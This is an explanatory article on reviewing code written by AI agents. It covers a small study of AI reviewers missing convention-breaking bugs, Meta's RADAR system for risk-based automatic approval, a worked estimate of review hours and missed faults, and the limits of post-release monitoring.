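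Using different models to review code won't catch violations of a rule that none of them has learned. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted five bugs that broke specialist conventions and asked four AI reviewers to find them without a specification. All four missed a breach of a medical-coding rule in every attempt. Another bug swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught it every time, but Claude described the swapped values as correct in all five attempts.

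Tests based on the written rules caught all five bugs. Zietsman knew where the bugs were when writing the tests, so the tests were bound to do well, and five bugs can't show how often such problems occur. But the medical-coding example shows why adding reviewers may not help. If only one manager knows a company's refund rule, no number of models can check code against it until someone writes it down.

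### Human review matched to risk

People can supply some of this missing knowledge, but they don't have time to read everything. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's response to this problem. It is also the source of the growth figures that Houck cites, a 106% rise in lines per diff and a 51% rise in diffs per developer. Meta attributes over 80% of the growth to coding agents. Over the same year, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

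Meta's RADAR system approves some code changes without a human reviewer. Fixed rules first exclude certain changes, including any that touch open-source code or code covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial reporting. The Sarbanes–Oxley exclusion is Meta's policy and doesn't establish what the law requires of other companies.

A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the diff is to cause a production incident (a failure in a live service). The default limit depends on where the diff came from, but each part of the company can set its own.

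| Source of the diff | Diffs that can continue |
|---|---|
| A person | The safest 5% |
| An automated source without special approval | The safest 20% |
| An approved automated source with a good record | The safest 50% |

Next, a language model reads the diff. To pass the diff, the model has to place every part in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of risk, the diff goes to a person. Automated diffs that pass are merged after a delay, during which a person can reject them. An engineer whose own diff passes can merge it immediately and have someone review it afterwards. A stricter check can remove the need for that later review.

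RADAR also keeps a record of each runbook, a stored set of instructions for one type of automated change. To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, and Meta limits how many diffs each runbook can merge in a day. Simple transformations that don't involve a language model can skip AI review of each diff once someone has approved the transformation itself.

RADAR had reviewed over 535,000 diffs and merged over 331,000 by the time of the paper. Meta reverted RADAR-reviewed diffs a third as often as other diffs, and they caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. Their median review time was also 35% shorter. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the time to close a diff, but a time can't fall by more than 100%.

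The safety figures look impressive, but RADAR handles changes that Meta already expected to be safe. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a case in which the riskiest 10% of diffs include 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% would then cause 40% of incidents, so their rate, relative to the riskiest group, would be

(0.4/0.9) / (0.6/0.1) ≈ 0.07,

or about one-fourteenth. The score alone can therefore produce a large difference, even if the automated review catches nothing. To find out what human review would have added, Meta could randomly send some eligible diffs to people and compare the results.

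Because the score predicts incidents, it may also give a low risk rating to a change that works but makes the code harder to understand. Automated approval removes a chance for colleagues to learn about the change. Adams and colleagues consider that loss acceptable so far, because RADAR handles different diffs from those people usually review, but they warn that this could change as the system expands.

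### An illustration of the hours involved

In a hypothetical example, a team reviews 100 pull requests a week at 30 minutes each, which takes 50 hours. With agents it produces 200 a week, which would take 100 hours to review at the same pace. The team classes half of them as low-risk and reads a random 10% of those. Of the rest, it spends twice as long on the 20 riskiest and the usual 30 minutes on each of the other 80.

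| Pull requests | Number read | Time on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 low-risk | 10 | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| 80 ordinary | 80 | 30 minutes | 40 hours |
| 20 high-risk | 20 | 1 hour | 20 hours |
| All 200 | 110 | | 65 hours |

The team saves 35 hours compared with reading everything, but still spends 15 more than it used to. Suppose 1% of the low-risk pull requests hide a serious fault, which is one a week, and automated checks catch half of them. If people catch every remaining fault in the pull requests they read, the number that slip through each week is

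100 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45,

or about 23 a year.

Reading the other 90 low-risk pull requests would take 45 hours a week and catch at most 0.45 faults, so the team would spend at least 100 hours on each fault it found. That is worthwhile for a payment system fault that would take 500 hours to fix, but not for a misaligned button. If reviewers catch only half of the faults in the code they read, the team would spend 200 hours on each fault it found.

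All of this depends on the 1% estimate, which the team can't easily check by sampling. Reading ten low-risk pull requests a week would turn up one hidden fault about every 20 weeks. If the true figure were 3%, the team would find one about every seven weeks. The team could take months to notice the difference, while missing about 70 faults a year. A team that is unsure of its risk labels should begin with a larger sample and reduce it later.

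### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can catch faults that appear only in real use. Meta releases changes in stages, watches its logs and other measurements, and quickly undoes any that cause trouble. If an export button starts crashing for one customer in 50, releasing the change to 500 customers first will almost certainly reveal it. If it crashes for one customer in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 will see it.

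Monitoring can miss faults that produce no crash or error message. An export may leave out the last row of a table, and customers may not notice for months. A page may show private data to anyone who guesses its address, and by the time someone finds the fault, undoing the change can't make the exposed data private again. Monitoring also doesn't help with code that works but that nobody understands. It is reasonable as the main check on a change to a button's colour, but poor as the main check on code that handles payments or passwords.

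The evidence for monitoring comes mainly from companies' descriptions of their own practice, and Meta's figures don't separate the effect of monitoring from that of the earlier checks. Few organisations in the LeadDev survey tracked the defects that reached customers, and without such records a team can't tell whether the changes it labels low-risk really are. Meta uses its records to check this, and can permanently bar a runbook from automatic merging if it has caused an incident.
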